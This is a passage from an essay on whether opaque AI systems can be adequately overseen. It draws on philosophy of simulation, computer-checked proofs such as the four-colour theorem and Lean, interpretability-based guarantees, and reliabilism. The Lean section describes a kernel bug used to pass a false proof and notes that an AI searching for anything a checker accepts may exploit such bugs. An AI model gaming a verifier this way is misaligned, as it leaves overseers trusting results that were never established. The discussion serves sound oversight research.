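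A group of ten thousand people working around the clock could check one token in less than eight months, although each would know only a tiny share of the steps. The 500-token answer would take them more than 300 years. So on Durán and Formanek's definition, the model is essentially opaque to any individual, and in all but the smallest cases to any organisation as well. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a handbook chapter, similarly applies Humphreys's definition to machine learning because trained models have too many weights for people to monitor.

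Whether any of these operations are relevant elements depends on what the check is supposed to justify. In a climate simulation, the arithmetic connects a forecast to equations that physicists have independent reasons to believe. If the equations describe the climate well and the arithmetic is right, that is a reason to believe the forecast. But a language model's arithmetic connects a token to weights that came out of training, and nobody has independent reasons to trust those weights. If the model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, someone could spend 6,300 years checking every operation and find no mistake. They would have learned only that the hardware did the arithmetic correctly, which engineers could have found out by running the model on a second machine and comparing the results.

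Single operations also rarely matter to what a model does. For example, developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. This slightly changes the results of a huge number of multiplications, but if done carefully, the model usually behaves much as before. The operations produce the output together, so the overseer needs to know what they do in combination.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks that classify images. With the weights and the input, one can trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, at least in a small network, but this does not reveal why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel also thinks that Humphreys put too much weight on speed. A computer performs even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to follow, but a person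 can read the log afterwards. And following one path through a program reveals little about the rest, because that path may be unusually simple, such as the one taken when an input immediately produces an error message.

The other side of Beisbart's dilemma looks different for language models than for simulations. Climate scientists can explain a simulation in terms of large elements such as the ocean and the atmosphere with almost no extra work, because programmers wrote those elements into the equations and know what they represent. Overseers of a language model start without any explanation at that level, because somebody has to discover the large elements first. Anthropic's researchers found one, a "Texas" feature between "Dallas" and "Austin". That feature is relevant and people can know about it, but the researchers could have missed others that also affected the answer. This is a reason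 to think that language models are more opaque than simulations, a question that Beisbart leaves to future research.

In one respect, language models are easier to study. An overseer can change the prompt and find out in seconds whether a model would have answered differently if the user had claimed to be a doctor, so Beisbart's complaint about computing time hardly applies. But each such question needs a new run.

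### Is the opacity really essential?

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman argues that when simulations are opaque, the cause is developers' failure to follow good software engineering practice rather than human limitations. Good practice includes dividing software into modules, parts with clearly defined jobs that programmers can test and repair separately. Developers who neglect this build up "technical debt", which means they save effort now but end up with software that is hard to maintain. According to Newman, well-structured software is not opaque.

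Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates some opacity. Modules are useful because they hide their inner details from programmers who work on other parts. These details still affect how the program runs, and a programmer may be wrong about them. Creel describes a case from cosmology in which scientists on the Dark Energy Survey did the same calculation with two standard software packages and got different results. By comparing the results, they found coding errors in software that their whole field had been using.

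Newman is right that developers can often prevent some of the opacity, and this matters for AI agents, which run inside a lot of ordinary software. Programmers write the code that gives an agent its tools, sets its permissions and logs its actions, and they can write it well or badly. But the network's weights come from training, which may produce parts with distinct functions. Researchers have found some of these parts, but no programmer planned them or documented what they do. Newman's argument is therefore weak evidence that people could have avoided the opacity of the network itself.

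In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro accepts Humphreys's definitions but argues that opacity comes in degrees, even when it is essential. Two people can differ in how much they know about the same process, and one process can be harder to know than another. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, its opacity to that person cannot fall below some minimum, but its present level may be well above that.

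San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L, which swings under gravity g at an angle θ from the vertical. It obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

No simple formula solves this for swings of any size, so scientists would normally have a computer approximate the solution numerically. For small swings, they can use the fact that sin θ is almost equal to θ, with the angle measured in radians. At 10 degrees, the difference is about half a percent. If they replace sin θ with θ, they can solve the equation by hand:

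θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which they release the pendulum. An opaque process has been exchanged for one that a physics student can follow from beginning to end.

San Pedro anticipates the objection that this is no longer a computer simulation. He replies that, in a broader sense, simulating something includes choosing and simplifying the model as well as doing the calculation. He also considers whether the opacity has only moved, because the expert knowledge that justifies the simplification may be opaque too. In this case it is not very opaque, since anyone can compare θ with sin θ on a calculator. A more serious limitation is that the formula is accurate only for small swings. At 90 degrees, θ is 57% larger than sin θ, so anyone who wants to know about large swings needs the computer again. Similarly, a bank could replace a neural network with a short list of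 rules for approving loans. Its staff could then follow every decision, but the rules might be less accurate and could not do the many other things a language model can.

Unlike Humphreys, who traced essential opacity to the nature of the agent, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that in some cases, including some in machine learning, opacity does not come from the agent's limitations and would remain without them. One possible case is a hardware fault that leaves no trace. Creel mentions that cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. If a flipped bit changed a result and nothing recorded the flip, even Susan might be unable to reconstruct what happened from the remaining data.

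If Alvarado is right, "essentially opaque to humans" covers two different problems. The first is a lack of time or memory, and more people or a computer could help an overseer with that. The second is a lack of records, and better tools for reading records will not help if no one kept any.

### Which kinds of opacity an overseer could remove

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical skills to understand them, and machine learning is hard to follow because of its scale and the way it works. Many complaints about opaque AI have nothing to do with how many operations a network performs. When a bank refuses to tell a customer why it turned down a credit card application, for example, the reason may be clear to the bank. Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) calls this "shallow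 opacity" because the people in charge could remove it if they wanted to.

Creel examines what remains opaque to experts, leaving aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. Experts may not know which algorithm a system follows (functional opacity), how its code carries out that algorithm (structural opacity), or what happened in a particular run, with particular data and hardware (run opacity). For trained networks, it also helps to separate how training turned the data into these weights from what the network learned as a result.

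| What is unknown | Example | Could an overseer remove the opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that someone keeps secret | A bank does not reveal why it refused a credit card | Yes, with the legal power to demand an answer |
| Facts that the overseer lacks the skill to understand | An official cannot read computer code | Yes, through training or by hiring a specialist |
| What happened in a particular run | A cosmic ray flipped a bit | Often, if someone kept records of the data, settings and hardware |
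| How the code works | Two cosmology packages gave different results | Largely, through good design and by comparing programs |
| How training produced the weights | Nobody knows which examples taught a model a bad habit | In part, with access to the training data and the means to retrain |
| What the network learned | Nobody knows what rule a model uses to classify images | In part, with the help of interpretability research |
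| The correctness of every operation | Checking one token takes 6,300 years | No |

An outside auditor may need a regulator's help to do anything about the first row, while a developer starts with access to nearly everything. The rows also need different remedies. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy about them but doesn't explain what the model learned. Creel's example of run opacity is a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again, partly from their past arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the predictions will be biased. Finding out how the police collected the data can reveal this, but reading the code will not.

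Knowing how a network learned is also not enough to know what it learned. Developers understand the training procedure, but two copies of a network that see the same examples in a different order can end up relying on different examples, so even a complete record of the training data may not explain why a particular weight has its value. An overseer who wants to repair a bias may need to know where it came from. For predicting the model's behaviour, it is more useful to know what the model learned, and this is where progress depends most on research that is still incomplete.

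### How much premise 2 proves

If the relevant elements are single operations, premise 2 is true of every large language model, and interpretability research will not change that. Researchers can find shorter descriptions of what a model does, but no one can check 2 × 10¹¹ operations one by one in a lifetime.

In that sense, however, premise 2 is also true of much ordinary computing. A phone performs billions of operations to play a short video, and a large company's payroll system may perform as many to pay its staff. If adequate oversight required knowing every operation, nobody could adequately oversee a payroll. A defender of the opacity argument could answer that programmers designed the payroll system and know what each part is for. That difference is a good reason to worry more about neural networks, but knowing the parts and their purposes is much coarser than knowing every operation.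 The answer therefore uses a different sense of "relevant" from the one that made premise 2 so easy to prove.

Premise 2 could instead mean that people cannot understand why a network produces its outputs. It is reasonable to call present language models very opaque under Beisbart's definition. But that means they are very difficult to understand, and the difficulty varies between outputs and may decrease as methods improve. It does not show that understanding is impossible, so it cannot support the conclusion that adequate oversight is impossible. It could support the weaker conclusion that oversight is inadequate wherever the task requires more understanding than anyone has yet achieved. Müller similarly thinks that people want "justification to an extent" from each other and from machines, and that they rightly demand more of it when the stakes are high.

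Defending the stronger conclusion requires finding something that overseers need to know and that no person could ever find out. An internal representation that matches no human concept might be an example, if it seriously affected the model's behaviour and people could not detect that effect in any other way. Another candidate is what Müller calls "deep opacity". When an organisation releases anonymous data, even the best experts cannot say everything the data might reveal about the people in it, because someone may later invent a better method of analysis or combine the data with other data. A developer who has to vouch for everything a language model might do is in a similar position, since users may prompt it in ways nobody has thought of yet. But an overseer who only has to notice when a payment has gone to the wrong account does not need to know any of this.

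## Proofs too long for anyone to check by hand

Overseers who cannot follow how a system reached a result may still be able to check the result. Mathematics is the best case for this approach, because a correct proof establishes a theorem no matter how someone found it. But some proofs are too long for any person to check. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers have argued over whether people can know a theorem when only a computer has checked the whole proof. AI systems have made the question more urgent, because they can now produce long proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

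### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and derived a contradiction, as Secco and Pereira explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017). If such maps exist, one of them must have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements of countries and proved that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that it cannot contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

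A country with exactly three neighbours is one of the easiest arrangements to rule out. If the smallest map that needs five colours had such a country, the mapmaker could merge it with a neighbour. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. When the mapmaker put the country back, its three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth free. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

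Alfred Kempe, who published a faulty proof in 1879, thought four cases like this would be enough. Appel and Haken needed 1,834 according to Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, or 1,936 according to Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*. The computer took more than a month to check them. People also had to examine about ten thousand neighbourhoods of countries by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and Paulson remarks that nobody seemed worried about errors in it.

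Appel recalled that at one early talk, listeners over 40 could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

### Did Appel and Haken do an experiment?

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematics is. On the traditional view, he wrote, a proof is convincing, surveyable (a person can check it) and formalizable (someone could write it out in a logical language in which every step follows by a fixed rule). Tymoczko thought this proof was convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted that part because they trusted the computer, and their trust depended on experience with hardware and programs. He concluded that running the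 program was an experiment, and that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem people knew partly from experience instead of by reasoning alone.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "surveyable" to mean both that a proof can be taken in at a glance and that it can be verified step by step. They recommend distinguishing local surveyability, the ability to check each step, from global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is more surveyable globally than locally, because a mathematician who could never work through all the cases can still understand why ruling them out proves the theorem.

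Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces a proof that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. The possibility that it contains a mistake is a reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but doesn't make it a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculation was partly empirical but denied that this was new, since people who calculate by hand also rely on experience. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a human's.

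People still disagree about whether relying on computers makes mathematics empirical. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how earlier technology moved mathematicians' standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, which accept both theory and well-designed experiments. Paulson, a computer scientist, thinks mathematicians have to accept that machines amplify human reasoning, but he doesn't think this makes mathematics empirical. Nobody accepts a conjecture as proved because many calculations agree with it. He mentions a 200-terabyte proof, which would take a person more than 300,000 years to read at 20 characters a second.

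Teller seems right that a proof's length does not change what a proof is. But his reply does not explain why people can be justified in believing that a proof is correct when they have not followed it, which an overseer would need to know.

### Relying on a computer as on memory or testimony

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people are entitled to rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. A mathematician halfway through a long argument may use a smaller result she remembers proving the day before, without proving it again. She does not first test her memory, and her published proof does not include the premise that her memory is good. Burge thought the same about testimony, or what other people say, and extended the idea to computers. On this view, Appel and Haken could accept their program's output without first proving that computers are reliable, but they would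 have lost this entitlement if they had learned that the machine was faulty.

Appel and Haken's program did only the reasoning they would have done themselves with enough time, whereas reading a thermometer adds a measurement of the world. They had to test the program to establish that it was carrying out their reasoning, but they did not infer the theorem from the test results.

Some philosophers wanted to extend Burge's entitlement to scientific simulations. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado objected in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) that science has stricter norms than everyday trust, so scientists have to earn confidence in a simulation through empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. The objection is strong because a simulation can go wrong in more ways than a proof. If the four-colour program follows valid rules and the machine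 works, its results are true. But a climate simulation may run exactly as its programmers intended and still get the climate wrong, because it approximates equations that already simplify the world.

### Why a neural network's answer is not enough

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accept Burge's view of the four-colour theorem and ask whether it also covers neural networks. They hold that the program was trustworthy because Appel and Haken knew its method and how the code carried it out. Appel and Haken could not follow the whole run, but at any moment they could in principle have said which map the computer was considering and what stage it had reached. Duede and Davey call such a program "mathematically transparent".

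Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to tell whether four colours are enough for a given map. The network makes no mistakes on test maps and classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable. But she does not know what method it uses, so she cannot say that it has done her reasoning for her. Its record gives her only ordinary inductive evidence. Burge made a similar point about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. People might reasonably bet on the genius's claims, but Duede and Davey do not think those people would know that the claims are theorems. Philosophers who hold that a reliable process is enough for knowledge would disagree.

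The difficulty disappears if the network also produces something that people can check. In 2023, researchers used a language model to write programs that search for cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to zero, using arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 3. One program found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Checking it is routine, because for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, exactly one other point would bring the total to zero. If none of those other points is in the collection, it is a cap set, and nobody has to know how the model came up with the program.

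Duede and Davey consider a network that produces a proof too long for people to check. If the proof is in a formal language, people can give it to a second program that verifies each step the way a person would. This proof checker is mathematically transparent, since its users could in principle say which inference it is checking, such as number 15,435, and which rule it is applying. They therefore know from the checker's output that the theorem is true, without relying on the network.

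This counts against premise 1 of the opacity argument, at least for mathematics. The people who use the result may know almost nothing about how the network found the proof. They have to understand the checker's method and code, but not every operation it performs.

### What a proof checker does

OpenAI used this arrangement on one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, an internal AI system proved that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents produced the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. While working on the problem, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and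 wrote about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading nonstop would need more than 700 years to get through it all.

Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. After the agents had finished, the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, and verifying it.

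Lean's core program, called the kernel, checks that each step of a formal proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. People and AI systems can look for a proof in any way they like, including with commands that fill in many steps automatically, but they have to produce a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. For example, a proof may use the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even to conclude that a number n is even. The kernel checks that the proof has already established that n is a multiple of 4, and rejects the proof if this step is missing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography, which a small trusted program can check even if it comes from an untrusted source.

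Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs. The work was "excruciatingly tedious", writes Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. The four-colour theorem did not get a full formal proof until 2005. Formal proofs are often far longer than the originals, and a commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that they are around 1,000 times as long for some results about idealised computers. AI now does most of this work. The same blog reports that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously difficult result, "hardly caused a stir".

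The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted Kumar's disproof. But the disproof was wrong. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. It got past Nanoda through a different bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers as saying they had a fix ready within an hour of the formal report. The incident came about six weeks before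 OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

Burge's entitlement lasts only while people have no reason for doubt, and the Collatz episode gave them one, at least for proofs by authors who might try to trick the checker. The official Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain innocent mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is sensible, because an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker before it finds a valid proof.

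For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file, and the tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment so that malicious code cannot tamper with the check. It then rechecks the proof with the kernel and confirms that the proof establishes the theorem in the trusted file. The July bug could get past comparator too, because comparator relied on the same kernel. Lean's developers want to add more independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. This would make mistakes less likely, but people would still have to trust some program.

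### What people still have to read

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. In 2025, someone posted a claimed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, and a reader on the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) quickly saw that the theorem as stated was false because it did not exclude zero. Half of zero is zero, so the sequence that starts there never reaches 1. The same mistake would allow a valid disproof of the formal statement that established nothing about the real conjecture.

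People therefore still have to make sure that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. This means reading the theorem and every definition it depends on. For Navier–Stokes, they have to check that the formal equations are the Navier–Stokes equations and that the definitions of "smooth" and "finite energy" match those in the official problem. They also have to notice which version of the problem the proof settles. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official rules allow. A reader who overlooked this might think the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force.

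They should also check the axioms. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, and most proofs use at most three standard ones. If the list includes "sorryAx", some step is unproved, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. If it includes an unfamiliar axiom, the author may have assumed what needed to be proved.

All this takes expertise, but far less reading than the proof does. OpenAI's written version, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is more than 116 pages long, and someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip most of it.

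### What understanding adds to a correct proof

Many mathematicians want more than a guarantee that a theorem is true. Terence Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. In a lecture reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he warned of 100,000-line proofs that even the people who prompted the AI might not understand.

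Tao divides solving a problem into stages. Someone finds a proof and verifies it, the author explains it, other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and eventually it should become part of the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up finding and verifying proofs the most, so he expects proofs to pile up at the later stages. Better writing by AI would only partly help. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Tao worries that a very polished AI proof would make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

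Understanding also lets people reuse a proof's ideas. A commenter on Computational Complexity notes that Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, introduced techniques that other mathematicians applied elsewhere. People who understand why a theorem is true can also tell when it will stop holding. Four colours are enough for every map on a flat sheet, but some maps on the surface of a doughnut need seven. To see which step of the proof depends on the flat surface, a mathematician has to understand the proof, not just know that a computer accepted it.

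A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example of what could go wrong. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) recounts that he imagined a company solving the problem out of public view, with enormous computing power, and adding almost nothing to mathematics. The actual outcome was somewhat better. OpenAI published a readable proof and described the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out "like spaghetti" while it speeds up. The approach also drew heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so experts already understood some of the ideas. Other AI proofs are harder to read. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked with AI on a related problem, wrote in a public statement that the first AI-generated proof his collaborator sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine.

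*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that people who value mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome useful truths from AI, even if no one understands them.

Which of them is right depends on what the result is for. An engineer who only needs to know that an equation has a solution can use a verified theorem without understanding its proof. Tao's rule protects the growth of knowledge across a whole field, and does not imply that every overseer needs to understand every result. But overseers often have to predict how a system will behave when conditions change, and understanding helps most with those predictions.

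### "This model is safe" is not a theorem

A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has written one that means "this model is safe". Such a statement would have to define harm, cover everything users might ask and account for what people do with the answers. Even a narrower claim, such as that a model never helps anyone make a biological weapon, would require a definition of "helps" that a computer could apply to any text.

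Some AI outputs have exact standards. If an agent writes a program to sort a list of names, an overseer can require a proof that the names always come out in alphabetical order. But a program that deletes every name would also meet this standard, because an empty list is in order. The standard must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. If people can overlook a requirement for sorting a list, they are much more likely to overlook one for an agent that runs part of a business.

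People can also prove exact statements about a neural network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that the accuracy of each of 151 very small transformers was at least some figure b. Each transformer received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest, which it did about 99.9% of the time.

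The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to run.

Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs that used knowledge of how the networks worked. Each network gave more attention to larger numbers and then copied the number it was attending to. Every increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention by about 3.4, so 60 received around 40 times as much attention as 57.

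They used this knowledge to avoid checking most inputs. For example, they proved that if a network handles simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12) correctly, it must also handle (5, 9, 40, 12) correctly. In other proofs, they replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for anything the approximations left out. The researchers tried 102 strategies, and the table shows average results for four of them.

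| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Dividing the network into its three main paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of how the network finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

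Dividing the network into three paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening it further lowered the guarantee much more. All four rows describe the same networks, whose actual accuracy was about 99.9%, so the lower figures reflect the limits of the proofs. When the researchers' account matched a network more closely, they could generally prove a higher figure with a proof of the same length. The results suggest that mechanistic understanding can shorten the proofs needed for guarantees, and that a guarantee can serve as a test of that understanding.

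The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Any simple account of a network leaves out small details with no describable pattern, and these omissions introduce errors. The errors often cancel out. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 each, half upwards and half downwards, add up to zero. But unless the researchers can prove that the errors will cancel, they have to allow for all hundred going the same way, which gives an error of 1. When they approximated several parts of the network separately and combined the worst cases, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. These networks had only one layer, whereas large language models have dozens, and the errors can build up from each layer to the next.

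Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might estimate what typically happens instead of proving what could happen in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their work, is interested in explanations of this kind. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes Mike Winer, a physicist who moved there in 2026, on why. He argues that interesting mathematical facts usually have explanations, and that a trained model's low error is one such fact. If researchers could explain it, they would know whether the model does well "for the right reasons". This approach would provide less certainty than a proof, but it might be possible for larger models.

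More recent work has extended formal guarantees to real language models, though for a narrower kind of claim. Researchers usually read a model's features from a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the model's activations. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to prove that the approximation stays close when someone rewords a sentence. They took a set of activations covering many rewordings and looked for the smallest δ for which they could prove that

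|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every list of activations h in the set and every position i in the list, where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's version of h. They found such limits for every layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but the limits were much looser in later layers. By retraining the autoencoder for one layer with the proof in mind, they reduced δ by about 90%.

Even after this, they could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest after rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. Swapping one word for a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Their method also cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they had to examine each layer separately. A small δ shows that the autoencoder closely matches one layer on those inputs, but an overseer could not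 use it to predict what the model will do.

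## Trusting a process because it is reliable

Nobody can prove that a language model will behave well whatever people ask it to do. But people rely on many things without such a proof and without knowing how they work. For example, a driver trusts a fuel gauge that has always been right. Computational reliabilism holds that people are likewise justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it. If this kind of trust is enough for adequate oversight, premise 1 of the opacity argument is false.

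### Reliable processes

In the 1970s, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. Someone who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not.

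Past success is evidence of reliability, but it is not the same thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. For example, a coffee machine that has made a hundred good cups with soft water may still clog with hard water.

Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman, who requires the process to be reliable but does not require the believer to show that it is. They want scientists to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a simulation reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents. If the program that generates this arrangement does not produce random ones, the results may be wrong, so scientists need a reason to trust that program too. This starts a chain of reasons,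 and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where it ends. In practice, people stop at something they have no particular reason to doubt, much as Burge thought mathematicians may do with their own memory.

### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Astronomers' simulations of the hot, magnetised gas around a black hole illustrate all four.

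- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match the real world closely enough for their purpose. To verify the gas simulations, research groups with separate programs have compared their results. To validate them, astronomers compare the simulated gas with observations, such as the size of the bright region and how much its brightness varies.
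- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists change the structure of a model and see which results stay the same. In some simulations the gas starts as a ring around the black hole, and in others it comes from the winds of nearby stars. A result that appears in both is less likely to be a side effect of one assumption.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The gas simulations have reproduced the observed properties of the black hole in the galaxy M87. That is a reason to use them again, although a method that works in one setting may fail in another.
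- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. But they think it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce.

Robustness analysis can also show which of a simulation's results to trust. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and their contacts and another that represented whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people affected was 5 to 10% larger in the second. Officials could therefore rely more on the predicted timing than on the predicted size.

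Scientists don't have to follow a simulation's calculation step by step to trust it, but they do need to know what it contains before they can vary it. Testers cannot vary a language model's "honesty" the way astronomers vary the source of the gas in a simulation, so they have to rely more on the model's track record.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He asks for three kinds of evidence: how well the system performs technically, whether its developers used sound scientific concepts, and whether the relevant community has examined and accepted it.

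Durán's example of a system that fails is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of them showing people without convictions, and the network classified about 95% correctly. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. So the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still thinks the network's classification would not justify believing that someone is a criminal, since facial features alone are no basis for that belief.

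A reliabilist has reason to care about the basis for the network's answers even if they are usually right, because 95% was its score on these photos, and its reliability in use may be very different. About 40% of the people in the photos were criminals. Suppose the police used the network on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were criminals, and it was still right 95% of the time about both groups. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals, compared with more than 90% in the original set. The network's accuracy might also drop, because it may have relied on a difference between the photos of criminals and the photos of other people that had nothing to do with crime, like the anglers' fingers in the pictures of fish.

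### Medical AI

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, even though they cannot inspect how it calculates them.

Of the four sources, they give the most weight to expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability can vary between hospitals. Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They are sceptical of programs meant to explain what another program is doing, because the explaining program may be just as opaque, and doctors would then need a reason to trust it too. But they accept such explanations as one more piece of evidence.

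Durán and Jongsma also think that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the program and put safety first. They have to weigh the harms of treating too early against those of treating too late, and knowing more about the program's calculations would not settle that.

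### Black hole imaging

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder ask when scientists can trust a method that nobody can follow. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world that work together like a single dish as wide as the Earth with most of its surface missing. Because of the gaps, many different images fit the same data, and astronomers need algorithms to fill them in. They use several algorithms and trust the features that keep appearing, such as a ring, but not the positions of bright spots on it, which change from one algorithm to another.

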